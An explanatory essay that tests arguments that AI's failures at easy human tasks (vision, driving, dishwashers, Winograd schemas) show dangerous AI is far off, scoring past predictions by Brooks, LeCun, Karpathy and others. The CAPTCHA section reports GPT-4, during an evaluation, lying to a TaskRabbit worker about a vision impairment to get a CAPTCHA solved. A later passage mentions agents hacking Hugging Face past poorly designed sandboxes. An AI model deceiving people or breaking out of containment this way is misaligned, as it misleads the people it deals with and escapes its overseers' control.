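# Hard Everyday Tasks as Evidence That Advanced AI Is Far Off

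## What is the argument from hard everyday tasks?

People often judge how close artificial intelligence (AI) is to becoming dangerous by what it still gets wrong. For decades, researchers and commentators have been reassured by its failures at things a child can do, such as recognising a bird, understanding a simple sentence or folding a shirt. They reason that if no machine can clear a dinner table, a machine that could outwit humanity must be a very long way off.

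An argument of this form is an everyday-task reassurance, and the task it names is its marker task. It can be a response to different fears. Some people worry that an AI will take control away from humans altogether. Others worry about particular dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as finding flaws in software, helping someone make a pathogen, persuading large numbers of people or automating AI research. Precautions against any of these take time and money, so people who believe the danger is decades away have a reason to put them off.

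Written out, with X for the marker task and Y for the feared ability, the argument runs:

1. AI cannot do X.
2. X is easy for people.
3. So Y is far off.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises alone, because neither mentions Y. Anyone who finds the argument convincing is assuming a link between X and Y, usually without stating it. There are at least three possible links, and they fail under different conditions.

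### Three ways to connect X and Y

In the ordering version of the argument, X is easier than Y and machines master easier tasks first, so they must master X before Y. This is the simplest version to test. If a machine does Y before any machine has done X, the ordering was wrong for that pair, whatever the reason.

In the shared-obstacle version, X and Y both require the same missing ingredient, such as common sense or a grasp of how physical objects behave. How easy people find X hardly matters here, since X serves only as a sign of whether AI has the ingredient. That sign can mislead, because engineers may find a way to do X without the ingredient, in which case success at X doesn't suggest that Y is near. Or Y may not need the ingredient. This version is also easy to revise after a prediction fails, because something like common sense is hard to measure except through tasks like X.

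The physical version of the argument is the strongest, because some advanced tasks include physical work. Growing a virus requires hands at a laboratory bench, so a system without hands cannot do it alone, however much it improves at writing or mathematics. But an AI might work through people who are willing, paid or deceived, and some harms, such as breaking into computers, don't require hands.

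Even if Y must come after X, and X is still undone, this only shows that Y isn't here yet, not that it is far off. X could arrive next year and Y a month later, and the ordering version of the argument would still be correct. To show that Y is far off, the argument needs an estimate of how long X will take, or of the gap between X and Y, and people who make the argument often leave that estimate out.

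### Moravec's observation, and a second comfort

Moravec's paradox, the best-known statement about easy and hard tasks in AI, counts against the ordering version. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that programmers could fairly easily get computers to match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but would find it hard or even impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perceiving the world and moving around it. Two years earlier, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had made a related point in *The Society of Mind*, writing that "in general, we're least aware of what our minds do best". People see and walk without noticeable effort, so they underestimate what these skills involve.

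The pattern is still recognisable. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds AI for robots, points out in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word) can solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but "can't write down the answer with a pencil".

The ordering version infers machine difficulty from human difficulty. Human difficulty is how much effort, training or time a task takes people. Machine difficulty is how much time, data or computing power it takes to build a system that does the task. If Moravec was even roughly right, this inference is unreliable, and a robot's trouble with plates sets no lower limit on when a program will do something that professors find hard. This objection doesn't affect the physical version or the shared-obstacle version,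 since neither depends on how hard people find X.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that people also take "false comfort" from the paradox. They infer that because machines are worst at perception and movement, robots will stay clumsy for a long time and whatever requires a body is safe for now. But he argues that robotics could have its breakthrough tomorrow, as computer vision did around 2012 after years as a standard example of the paradox. He thinks the same habit of thought leads to the opposite error, in which people extrapolate from chess to open-ended fields such as law and science and become alarmed about imminent superhuman reasoning. He adds that nobody has ever tested the paradox.

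Narayanan's complaint about Moravec's paradox weakens the prediction that robots will stay clumsy for decades more than it helps the argument that AI will master tasks in order of human difficulty. The prediction depends on the paradox being a reliable rule. But a few clear reversals are enough to cast doubt on the ordering, and there were already some by 1988, in checkers and intelligence tests.

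### Rodney Brooks in 2014

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose earlier company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, gave one of the fullest reassurances about AI based on hard everyday tasks. He posted it on the blog of his next company, Rethink Robotics, on 10 November 2014 (*Some AI items*, 2014), and the robotics site Robohub reposted it a day later as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). Brooks was answering prominent technology figures from outside AI who had warned about malevolent machines. He advised people to "relax" and thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years".

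Brooks drew his evidence largely from what robots and image classifiers did not understand. A program might separate pictures of cats from other pictures without knowing what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. The Roomba could navigate around rearranged furniture and circle over a dirty patch until it was clean, but it treated a person like any other obstacle. Brooks noted that dogs, and even sheep, have some expectations about humans.

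All three versions appear in the essay. The shared obstacle is understanding. A machine that does not know humans exist can hardly form intentions towards them, and Brooks thought malice would require both intent and a grasp of human goals. The physical version appears in his list of what a successfully malevolent AI would need, which includes "dexterous hands and/or other tools that could out manipulate people". The inclusion of "other tools" weakens this version considerably, since software is a tool.

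Brooks used flight to illustrate the ordering version. People had built winged machines for more than a century, but only very recently had researchers such as Russ Tedrake at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got one to land on a branch, as birds do constantly. Brooks argued that this took mathematical work on the physics of stalling, and that more computing power alone would not have been enough. He wrote that each thing a malevolent AI would need was much harder than that landing, and that achieving them all would take "most likely, centuries". He thought that with spectacular luck, the next 30 years might bring an AI with "the intentionality of a lizard".

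The flight example illustrates well that progress can be slow and that extra computing power does not guarantee it. But it also suggests that a technology can become dangerous long before it can do everything a bird can, since aircraft crossed oceans and bombed cities many decades before one perched on a branch.

Brooks also cited a review of 95 predictions about human-level AI, by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By his account, experts had done no differently from non-experts, and the predictions clustered at 15 to 25 years after they were made. He took this to mean that "no one knows, they just guess". That is a fair reason to doubt confident short forecasts, but it is an equally good reason to doubt a forecast of "centuries". Brooks's claim was unusually strong among people who have used everyday failures to calm fears, because he gave a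 distance in time and called worry about intentionally evil AI "pure fear mongering".

### Yann LeCun's cats and dinner table

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. He led AI research at Meta for 12 years and now runs the company AMI Labs. He has made the comparison with animals and children more persistently than anyone, but he draws different conclusions from it on different occasions.

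LeCun first used rats as his benchmark, in lecture slides from a New York University course in spring 2006. He observed that chess and integrals had turned out to be computationally simple, while perception and common sense, which even a mouse has, had not. He then wrote, "We will achieve rat-level intelligence before we achieve human-level". So he had accepted Moravec's point but still ranked intelligence, by animal instead of by human effort. Brooks's lizard fits the same ranking.

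By about 2018 LeCun had changed his comparison from a rat to a house cat. He said in a talk that AI had not reached a cat's level, and he still held that view in 2022, according to The Decoder. In a June 2023 talk he added a child to the comparison, saying that an AI could pass the bar exam but could not load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old could "learn in 10 minutes". Citi Newsroom quoted his conclusion: "Until we can do this, we are not going to have human-level intelligence". His slides of 24 January 2024 list a ten-year-old who can clear the dinner table "in one shot", a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours, and a house cat that can "plan complex actions".

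Journalists have linked these comparisons to fears about AI. An Observer article of 15 February 2024, *Meta's A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter*, reported that LeCun thought the widespread fear of powerful AI was largely imaginary because the technology had not reached even the level of a cat. That October, the Wall Street Journal ran an interview with him under a headline about AI being dumber than a cat. It asked whether AIs would soon become powerful enough to be a hazard, and Mind Matters quotes him as replying that this was "complete B.S."

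When LeCun explains himself at length, he uses the everyday tasks to support a narrower claim about methods, that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. This is the shared-obstacle version of the argument. In his long interview of 7 March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he contrasts passing the bar exam with driving and loading a dishwasher, cites Moravec, and asks "What are we missing?" His answer is a model of the physical world, together with lasting memory, reasoning and planning. He argues that text cannot supply the world model, partly because there is too little of it. A language model of the time learned from about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for some 16,000 hours, and in that time the optic nerve, at roughly 20 megabytes a second, has carried about 10¹⁵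 bytes, fifty times as much.

In the same interview, he gives other reasons for not fearing an AI takeover. He says superintelligence will not arrive as a sudden event, and designers will build in guardrails and improve them over time, as engineers did with jet engines. He also says machines will have no drive to dominate unless someone builds one in, and well-behaved AIs will hold rogue ones in check. These reasons are independent of his argument about dishwashers and his claim that language models lack a world model. He does return to the cat comparison, saying he expects cat-level systems first and gradual progress from there. That is in some tension with his remark, minutes earlier, that intelligence "is not a linear thing that you can measure with a scale".

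LeCun gave Fridman a version of the argument about physical tasks. He said that written instructions for a chemical or biological weapon don't get anyone through the laboratory work, just as 50 experienced engineers with precise plans for a rocket engine would still blow up a dozen before one worked.

LeCun has never treated the everyday failures as proof that machines will stay behind. His slides of 28 March 2024 say both "We are missing something really big!" and that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains. *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (Currin, 2024) describes his lecture at Columbia University that October, which was about how to get there. He has been less settled on timing. *AGI vs. Human-Level AI* (Choe, 2022) reproduces a Facebook post in which LeCun reasons that because nobody knows how many new concepts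 are missing, "we can't predict how long it's going to take". Two years later, on the podcast, he said "at least a decade and probably much more".

LeCun was still using these comparisons in 2026. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he said that current systems do not come close to animals in understanding the physical world and planning, and that the field needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs". The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reported that in Paris in July he pointed to the absence of domestic robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere, and again to the ten-year-old and the cat. He again concluded that language models are not enough. However, he now estimated both the internet's text and the child's visual input at about 10¹⁴ bytes. This removed the fifty-fold gap of 2024, so his argument now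 rested on the kind of data instead of the amount.

LeCun's reassurances in October 2026 relied less on housework. On 1 October, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he considered a run of incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain AI agents. The incidents included OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His claim is about engineering and doesn't depend on whether robots can do housework. He came closest to the old argument in Seoul on 12 October. Park Ji-eun of the Korean outlet iNews24 reported, in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026), that LeCun thought current AI was not smart enough to control humanity and was little more than a replay of accumulated human knowledge. He made an exception for mathematics and software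 development, which is a large exception for anyone worried about computer security.

### How to score a claim

People can easily misremember claims like these as sillier or wiser than they were. Scoring a claim fairly starts with four details from its original wording: the date, the task, the threshold (how well or how quickly the machine must do the task) and the horizon (when the machine is predicted to do it by, or not to do it before).

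| Claim | Task or level | Threshold | Horizon | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brooks, November 2014 | AI with a lizard's intentionality | None given | 30 years at the luckiest | AI well past a lizard before late 2044 |
| Brooks, November 2014 | Malevolent AI | Understanding of the world and of people; hands or other tools | A few hundred years | Such an AI at any point in that time |
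| LeCun, June 2023 | Loading a dishwasher | Learning it in ten minutes | None | Human-level AI while no robot meets the threshold |
| LeCun, March 2024 | One system that learns from video, remembers, reasons and plans | Human performance | At least ten years | Such a system before March 2034 |

The date of a claim matters because people often repeat the same claim years later. "Not yet at cat level" in 2018 is a different claim from the same words in 2026, and the period each covers starts when it was made. Otherwise, someone could renew the reassurance every year and it could never be checked. The date also separates the observation from the forecast, since Brooks could be right about what a Roomba understood in 2014 and wrong about the following century.

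Most disputes over these claims are about what a machine must do to refute them. In LeCun's example, a ten-year-old learns to load a dishwasher in minutes. A robot that loads one well after thousands of hours of recorded practice can do the task but didn't learn it that quickly. LeCun's claim therefore holds if the robot must learn as fast as the child, but appears to fail if it only has to load the dishwasher. The scorer has to choose between these readings based on the speaker's words, before looking at what happened. Brooks's lizard comparison lacks a clear threshold because nobody has said how to tell when a machine has a lizard's intentionality.

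Nobody can refute a claim that something is "far off" if the claim gives no date. Evidence can only weaken it, for instance when machines acquire one supposedly distant skill after another. A claim about order is a partial exception, because it can be refuted without a date. LeCun's "until we can do this" is wrong if human-level AI arrives first, whatever the year. Predictions with very long horizons can be refuted much sooner than they can be confirmed. An early arrival could refute Brooks's prediction of a few hundred years at any time, but no one alive today will see it confirmed.

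The standard for success also needs to be specified. A demonstration shows that a machine did the task at least once under favourable conditions, as in the branch landing that impressed Brooks. Reliable performance is a higher standard, and deployment, meaning regular use by customers in places the developer did not prepare, is higher still. Marker tasks and feared abilities may need different standards. For example, a household robot that drops one plate in fifty is hard to sell, but a hacking program that gets into one company in fifty is already dangerous.

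## What became of claims about seeing and driving?

Brooks and LeCun thought machines had a long way to go, but the best-known early forecast about machine vision made the opposite mistake of being too optimistic. On 7 July 1966 the mathematician Seymour Papert wrote *The Summer Vision Project*, a plan for summer workers in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI group to build "a significant part of a visual system" (Papert 1966). Their programs would divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe the regions, and then name the objects by matching them against a list of known ones. In July the programs would handle non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders on a plain background, and in August they would move on to things like a cigarette packet with writing on it, and then to tools and cups.

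Retellings have exaggerated the story. In the hover text of a 2014 xkcd comic, Marvin Minsky gives the job to "a couple of undergrads" and expects them to finish by the end of the summer. Papert in fact named eleven people and hoped for a landmark in pattern recognition, a smaller goal than solving vision.

Even the modest version was far too optimistic. Adolfo Guzmán, one of the eleven, finished a thesis in 1968 on separating the objects in line drawings of blocks. The *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) still described the group's vision work in detail. At the turn of the century, researchers still regarded naming the objects in an ordinary photograph as a distant goal. In a note to *Summer Vision Programs*, Leslie Lamport, another of the summer workers and later a Turing Award winner, calls the memo he wrote about his programs "of no technical interest", and he has no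 memory of it.

Papert set a task and a rough deadline but didn't say how well the program had to perform, and he was wrong by decades on any sensible standard. He didn't explain why he thought a summer might be enough to get a computer to recognize cups and tools, though Minsky's later remark about skills people don't notice they have suggests a reason.

### The president's foot on the scale

By 2012 the mood had turned pessimistic. On 22 October, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford and later Tesla's director of AI, published a blog post arguing that computer vision and AI were "really, really far away". His example of a hard task was getting the joke in a White House photograph. According to the caption reproduced in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024), the photograph shows Barack Obama's trip director, Marvin Nicholson, weighing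 himself in a university locker room in Austin in August 2010 while Obama, behind him, puts a toe on the scale.

Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, listed what a viewer has to work out:

- Some of the people are reflections, since there are three mirrors in the scene.
- One of the men is Obama, although his face takes up only a few pixels.
- The other man is standing on a scale. The scale itself is a few white pixels against a pale background, so the viewer infers it mainly from his posture.
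- A foot pressing on a scale adds force, so the reading will be too high.
- The man can't see the foot and probably can't feel it.
- People are self-conscious about their weight, so in a few seconds the reading will confuse him.
- The onlookers are smiling because they know this and he doesn't.
- Presidents don't usually do this sort of thing, which makes it funnier.

People do all this in about half a second. (Karpathy also placed the scene in a hallway, so one of his own inferences was slightly off.)

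Karpathy made the shared-obstacle argument unusually explicit by listing the missing ingredients. The systems of the time labeled images or drew boxes around objects, and he thought this work was disconnected and said it "only half works". He doubted that much more data and a better learning algorithm would be enough. He suspected that a computer might need a body and years of interaction with the world before it could interpret scenes as people do.

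On his blog's index page, Karpathy describes the post as one for people "who like to think that AI is anywhere close", so he treated the photograph as evidence about AI in general. He found the distance depressing and wasn't trying to calm anyone. He didn't mention danger or give a date.

### What changed in 2012

Earlier in the same month, the organisers of the ImageNet contest had released that year's results. Entrants wrote programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and a program made an error when the correct label was not among its five best guesses. A deep neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto had an error rate of 16.4%. *talk about cv*, a blog post in Chinese, gives the next two error rates as 26.2% for the University of Tokyo and 26.8% for Oxford, and says these teams used nearly the same conventional methods. The network's lead over second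 place was about sixteen times the gap between second and third.

Karpathy mentioned ImageNet in his post as an example of how narrow the field's tests were. The criticism was fair, since labeling a photograph of a scale correctly is far from understanding why the photograph is funny.

The ideas behind the winning network were old. According to Karpathy, a 1989 paper by LeCun and colleagues described the first practical use of a neural network trained from end to end by backpropagation, which adjusts every connection in proportion to its share of the error. Narayanan similarly writes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that the science of deep learning was largely in place before Moravec published his book in 1988, and that Moravec didn't know it.

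Researchers had lacked computing power and labelled images. "We just did not have the computers that we needed," LeCun says in *Helping robots see the big picture*. A network needed millions of labelled images, and the supercomputers of the 1980s were too slow and had too little memory to learn from that many. Older collections held only a few hundred categories and tens of thousands of images, which a large network would have memorised. So most researchers gave up on the approach, and machine vision improved slowly.

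Two developments outside AI ended the shortage of data and computing power. People had put enormous numbers of photographs on the internet, and the graphics processors that chipmakers had developed for video games happened to suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Someone who followed only the contest scores would have seen small gains each year and a neglected method with a poor record. They could not have told from the failures how much more data and computing power the method needed, or that both were about to become cheap. Even afterwards, according to *talk about cv*, many people in the field were annoyed by the result and thought it was nonsense.

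The best error rate then fell quickly, reaching 6.7% by 2014. Karlsson, in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, recounts how Microsoft reached 4.94% the following year. That narrowly beat the score Karpathy had achieved by labelling the images himself, and newspapers reported that computers had overtaken people. Karlsson objects that machines and people make different kinds of mistakes. The machines took a king crab for a strawberry and a salt shaker for hairspray, which no person would. This is a good objection to the word "surpassed", but the results still contradict any prediction that naming objects would stay out of machines' reach.

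### A bird in five years

In the xkcd comic, published in September 2014, a programmer needs a few hours to make an app check whether a photo was taken in a national park, but "a research team and five years" to make it check whether the photo shows a bird. The caption describes this as the difference between "the easy and the virtually impossible".

The comic was already out of date when it appeared. Flickr, the photo-sharing site, soon responded with a web page that did both jobs. The company explained that its vision team had spent the past year training deep networks to recognise more than a thousand things, including birds. explain xkcd's page *1425* records the company's joke that the bird half "took us less than 5 years to build". On the comic's tenth anniversary, Willison (2024) wrote that the task had gone from PhD-level to trivially easy.

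The programmer's estimate of the staff and time required wasn't foolish. Flickr did need a research team, and it built on published methods that had taken other people much longer than five years to develop. But calling the task "virtually impossible" was wrong. Randall Munroe, who draws xkcd, follows computing far more closely than most people do, and he was still about two years out of date. Anyone who cites a marker task from general knowledge also risks choosing one that a machine has already done.

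### Getting the joke

Karpathy's test took longer. A correct explanation of the Obama photograph from a current model would prove little, since the picture is famous and Karpathy's explanation of the joke has been online since 2012. Unfamiliar jokes make a better test, and the New Yorker's weekly cartoon caption contest supplies many.

In *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*, Hessel, Marasović and colleagues (2022) asked models to pick a cartoon's real caption from five candidates. The best model that worked from the image scored 30 percentage points below people. The researchers also asked models to explain winning captions, which is closer to what Karpathy had in mind. They gave GPT-4 a written description of the scene instead of the image, but judges still preferred the human explanation more than two-thirds of the time.

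Four years later, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, reported that OpenAI's o3 chose the right caption 83% of the time. Their 21 non-expert volunteers scored 53%, and a professional captionist scored 100%. Machines therefore appear to have gone from 30 points behind people to 30 points ahead, but much of that change comes from lower human scores, since Hessel's participants had scored about 94% on the same kind of question. Vural and colleagues also suggest that o3 may have had an advantage because OpenAI has a partnership with the New Yorker's publisher.

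Results on choosing the funnier of two captions are harder to interpret. When the pairs came from the magazine's finalists, the captionist again scored 100%, against 63% for o3. But on the closest pairs from the readers' vote, the captionist agreed with the crowd only 40% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, and o3 agreed 55% of the time. When two captions are close enough, there may be no correct answer about which is funnier.

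Karpathy's "very, very far" turned out to mean between ten and fourteen years for a fair part of the task. Whether that counts as far depends on what one needs the time for. His list of missing ingredients was less accurate. o3 learned without a body or a childhood, from text, images and other digital data, using methods that descend from the ones he doubted. He was right that the knowledge of how a scale works would have to come from somewhere, and much of it seems to have been available in writing.

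Machine vision is still uneven. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* compares general-purpose models with specialist vision systems on standard tasks. The general-purpose models do worse on all of them, and they trail by more when judging depth and the angles of surfaces than when identifying what is in an image. Later models have other odd weaknesses, such as difficulty reading clocks.

### CAPTCHAs

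Website owners relied on machines staying bad at perception. They used CAPTCHAs, which are tests that most people can pass and current programs can't, to keep out programs that open accounts or post spam in bulk. In a typical CAPTCHA, the user types out a distorted word.

Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford gave the idea a formal basis in *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (2003). They called a problem hard if no existing program solves it at a given success rate within a given time, and if the AI community agrees that such a program would be difficult to find. By this definition, a website's security depends on expert opinion at the time. They compared this with cryptography, where many systems are safe only because mathematicians have not yet found a fast way to factor large numbers. They also argued that there is a benefit either way, because sites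 can tell people from programs if the test holds, and AI has solved a useful problem if someone breaks it.

Programs passed the simplest CAPTCHAs soon after the argument was made. In 2003 a program by Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik at Berkeley passed Yahoo's single-word test 92% of the time and a harder test with overlapping words 33% of the time. In 2011 a Stanford team defeated 13 of 15 tests from popular websites, but not the two that Google ran. In 2014 Google researchers reported 99.8% accuracy on the hardest category of the company's distorted text. When Andrew Searles and colleagues timed some 1,400 people on the tests in use in 2023, people read distorted text correctly between 50% and 84% of the time. The picture grids that replaced the text, in which users click every square with a traffic light, for example, lasted until 2024. That year researchers at ETH Zurich solved all the grids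 they encountered, compared with about 70% in earlier attempts.

A program that reads one difficult word in three can still open fake accounts, because it can try again without penalty, though it would be useless for digitising a library. The Stanford team counted a test as broken once a program passed it 1% of the time. So the tests failed as protection well before machines could read distorted text as well as people could.

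The argument that CAPTCHAs are useful whether or not programs can pass them was partly right. The Google system that read the distorted text grew out of useful work on reading house numbers in street photographs. But some tests had design flaws that let a program pass without reading especially well, and researchers learned little about vision from defeating them.

A program also didn't always need to see. Before GPT-4's release in 2023, outside evaluators gave it the goal of getting past a CAPTCHA, with a researcher carrying out some of its steps. GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the test. In this case, the machine's failure at an everyday visual task gave no protection, because it could recruit a person who could do the task.

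### Turning left across traffic

A car can't try again after a bad turn, and that difference explains a good deal of what happened to forecasts about driving.

The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane made the classic case for pessimism in *The New Division of Labor* (2004). They were writing about jobs and had no view on dangerous AI. They reasoned that a computer follows rules, so it can take over a task only if somebody can write the rules down. A truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic deals with approaching cars, traffic lights, pedestrians, shopfronts and perhaps a police officer waving at the same time. Drivers can do this but can't fully explain how. Philosophers and economists call such skill tacit knowledge, after Michael Polanyi, who wrote that people know more than they can tell. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering all the rules, so they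 expected driving to remain a human job.

The first big test seemed to prove them right. In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could drive itself along a 142-mile route in the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle covered a little over seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's won.

The desert race had no oncoming traffic, so Levy and Murnane could still say that no machine had done the task in their example, turning left across it. DARPA's next race, in November 2007, took place among other moving cars on the streets of a disused air force base. In the qualifying rounds, the vehicles had to merge into traffic and turn left across it. Six teams completed the final. A machine had therefore done this task about three years after the book came out, although on a closed site with professional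 drivers in the other cars. In October 2010, Google revealed that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads in California, with a person behind the wheel ready to take over.

Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down everything a driver knows, but engineers didn't have to. Laser scanners measured the distance to oncoming cars, which a human driver can only estimate. Detailed maps gave the car the locations of lanes and traffic lights in advance. Networks of the kind that won ImageNet learned from examples what a pedestrian looks like. Karpathy had asked how anyone could even begin to write an algorithm to understand a photograph, and the answer was also to have a network learn from examples.

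After 2010 the main errors came from optimists.

| Who and when | Promise | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sergey Brin of Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people will have self-driving cars available within five years | The first driverless service open to the general public in the US began in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area |
| Ford, August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride service by 2021 | Ford wound up its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
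| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Almost none by 2021 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such trip by then |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None in 2020. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with a staff member in each car |

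These were people with access to the best information, and several had ridden in the cars, which may have been part of the trouble. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy, who had spent five years working on self-driving at Tesla, recalled a faultless ride in one of Google's cars in about 2014. The company still took many more years to sell rides widely. He described the work in between as a march of nines, in which each added nine of reliability takes about as much effort as the one before, so that going from 90% to 99% takes about as much as getting to 90% did.

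Driving requires very high reliability. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every death on the road, so a thousand perfect miles is almost no evidence that a driverless car is as safe as a human driver. Mistakes can also have serious consequences. In October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

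Google's project became the company Waymo, which in February 2026 was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six US metropolitan areas, with nobody in the driver's seat. In 127 million driverless miles through September 2025, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than Waymo's estimate for human drivers on the same kinds of roads. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison, since human drivers would have caused only one or two over that distance. An earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) bears directly on Levy and Murnane's example. It found 96% fewer injury-causing crashes between vehicles at intersections, one of the largest improvements it measured.

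The cars still get stuck in situations most drivers could handle. When a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road, and the company suspended the service for a time. Waymo operates only in areas it has prepared for, and its cars can get advice from remote staff. LeCun was therefore right when he complained in July 2026 that no car can drive itself everywhere. The 17-year-old in his example also still learns to drive faster than Waymo's cars, which needed millions of miles on the road and billions more in simulation.

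Machines proved able to drive, which the pessimists had doubted, but turning a demonstration into a service took longer than the optimists expected. Machines made the left turns in 2007, and the first driverless rides opened to the public thirteen years later. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan takes driving as evidence that society usually has plenty of time to react to a new ability and often wastes it. He is right about taxis, but they were delayed mostly because they must almost never fail, a requirement that didn't apply to the programs that beat CAPTCHAs.

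## What became of puzzles chosen because people find them easy?

Karpathy's photograph and Levy and Murnane's left turn were examples that happened to suit an argument. Other researchers built whole tests from things people find easy, hoping that a program could pass only if it had whatever people have. These tests produce dated scores, which make the shared-obstacle version of the argument easier to check.

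### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2011 the Canadian computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schema challenge as a better measure of understanding than the Turing test. His best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Anyone asked what is too large will say the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", the answer becomes the suitcase. Both sentences have the same grammar, so the reader seems to need knowledge of objects and containers.

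The pairing makes the test hard to cheat. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that the examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random. A crude rule such as "choose the nearest noun" is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so on average it scores 50%, the same as guessing, while people score around 95%. Levesque also excluded pairs that word association would give away. A sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because it was going so fast is unsuitable, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

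For years programs made almost no progress on these puzzles. Six systems entered the only contest, held in 2016, and the best scored 58% on 60 pronoun problems. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on Levesque's type of sentence to 2018, at 57.1%. After large language models arrived, Vid Kocijan's team reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1% that November.

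In early 2020, some writers still treated Winograd schemas as a test machines had yet to pass, although models had already scored above 90% on the standard collection. In February, Mind Matters wrote that "here, we can relax", because machines lack common sense, and used Terry Winograd's original sentence from 1972 as its example. Around the same time Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist sceptical of AI risk, published a list of warning signs that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, was on its way. According to the summary in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, the list included limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas. Given the models' scores, either that warning sign had already appeared or it was a poor one.

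### What the panel predicted

The schemas also feature in a well-known story from *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017). Most of the eminent AI researchers on a conference panel agreed that AGI was very far off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, asked the panel from the audience to name the "least impressive accomplishment" they were very confident AI would not manage within two years.

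After a silence, two panellists answered. One said, "A robot puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them". The other named Winograd schemas, on which programs had recently scored 50–60%, and predicted that "in the next two years, we will not get 80, 90% on that".

The expert's schema prediction was right. Yudkowsky doesn't date the panel, but his details fit a meeting at Asilomar in California in January 2017. He wrote that October that the predictor had a year left, so the deadline fell between late 2018 and early 2019. Kocijan's 72.5% was still news in May 2019. Yudkowsky mentions an unexpected breakthrough a few months after the panel, with a score of up to 70%, but says it fell short of the threshold. Neither of the two histories of the challenge records a result like that on the standard collection before 2019.

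AI systems solved the schemas less than a year after the later of the two possible deadlines. A panellist who had predicted ten years with the same confidence would have been badly wrong.

Yudkowsky was more interested in the silence. He thought it showed that the panel had no real model of progress behind its agreement that AGI was decades away. That is a lot to infer from a pause, since few people like to make a precise prediction in front of their colleagues, and Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind might have taken any answer as a challenge, was in the room. Still, the panellist's answer shows that even an expert could not predict very far ahead. The panellist knew the field, chose a task that looked safe, and set a clear threshold, yet the prediction proved right by only a matter of months.

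### Did the models cheat?

Kocijan and colleagues accept that machines have beaten the Winograd Schema Challenge, but they don't think the machines have common sense. Several of them had a stake in the question. Davis, for example, wrote most of the schemas, at about three an hour.

Their case rests partly on flaws in the sentences. Trichelair and colleagues had found that word association is enough to solve 37 of the 273 in the standard set. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, which is easy to resolve because people talk about repairing roofs far more than repairing trees. Elazar and colleagues then tightened the scoring and changed how the models trained, and scores dropped significantly. They also suspected that some of the answers had leaked into the training text. Even without leaks, a model that practises on pronoun problems might learn that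 small things fit into large ones but be able to use that fact only to resolve pronouns.

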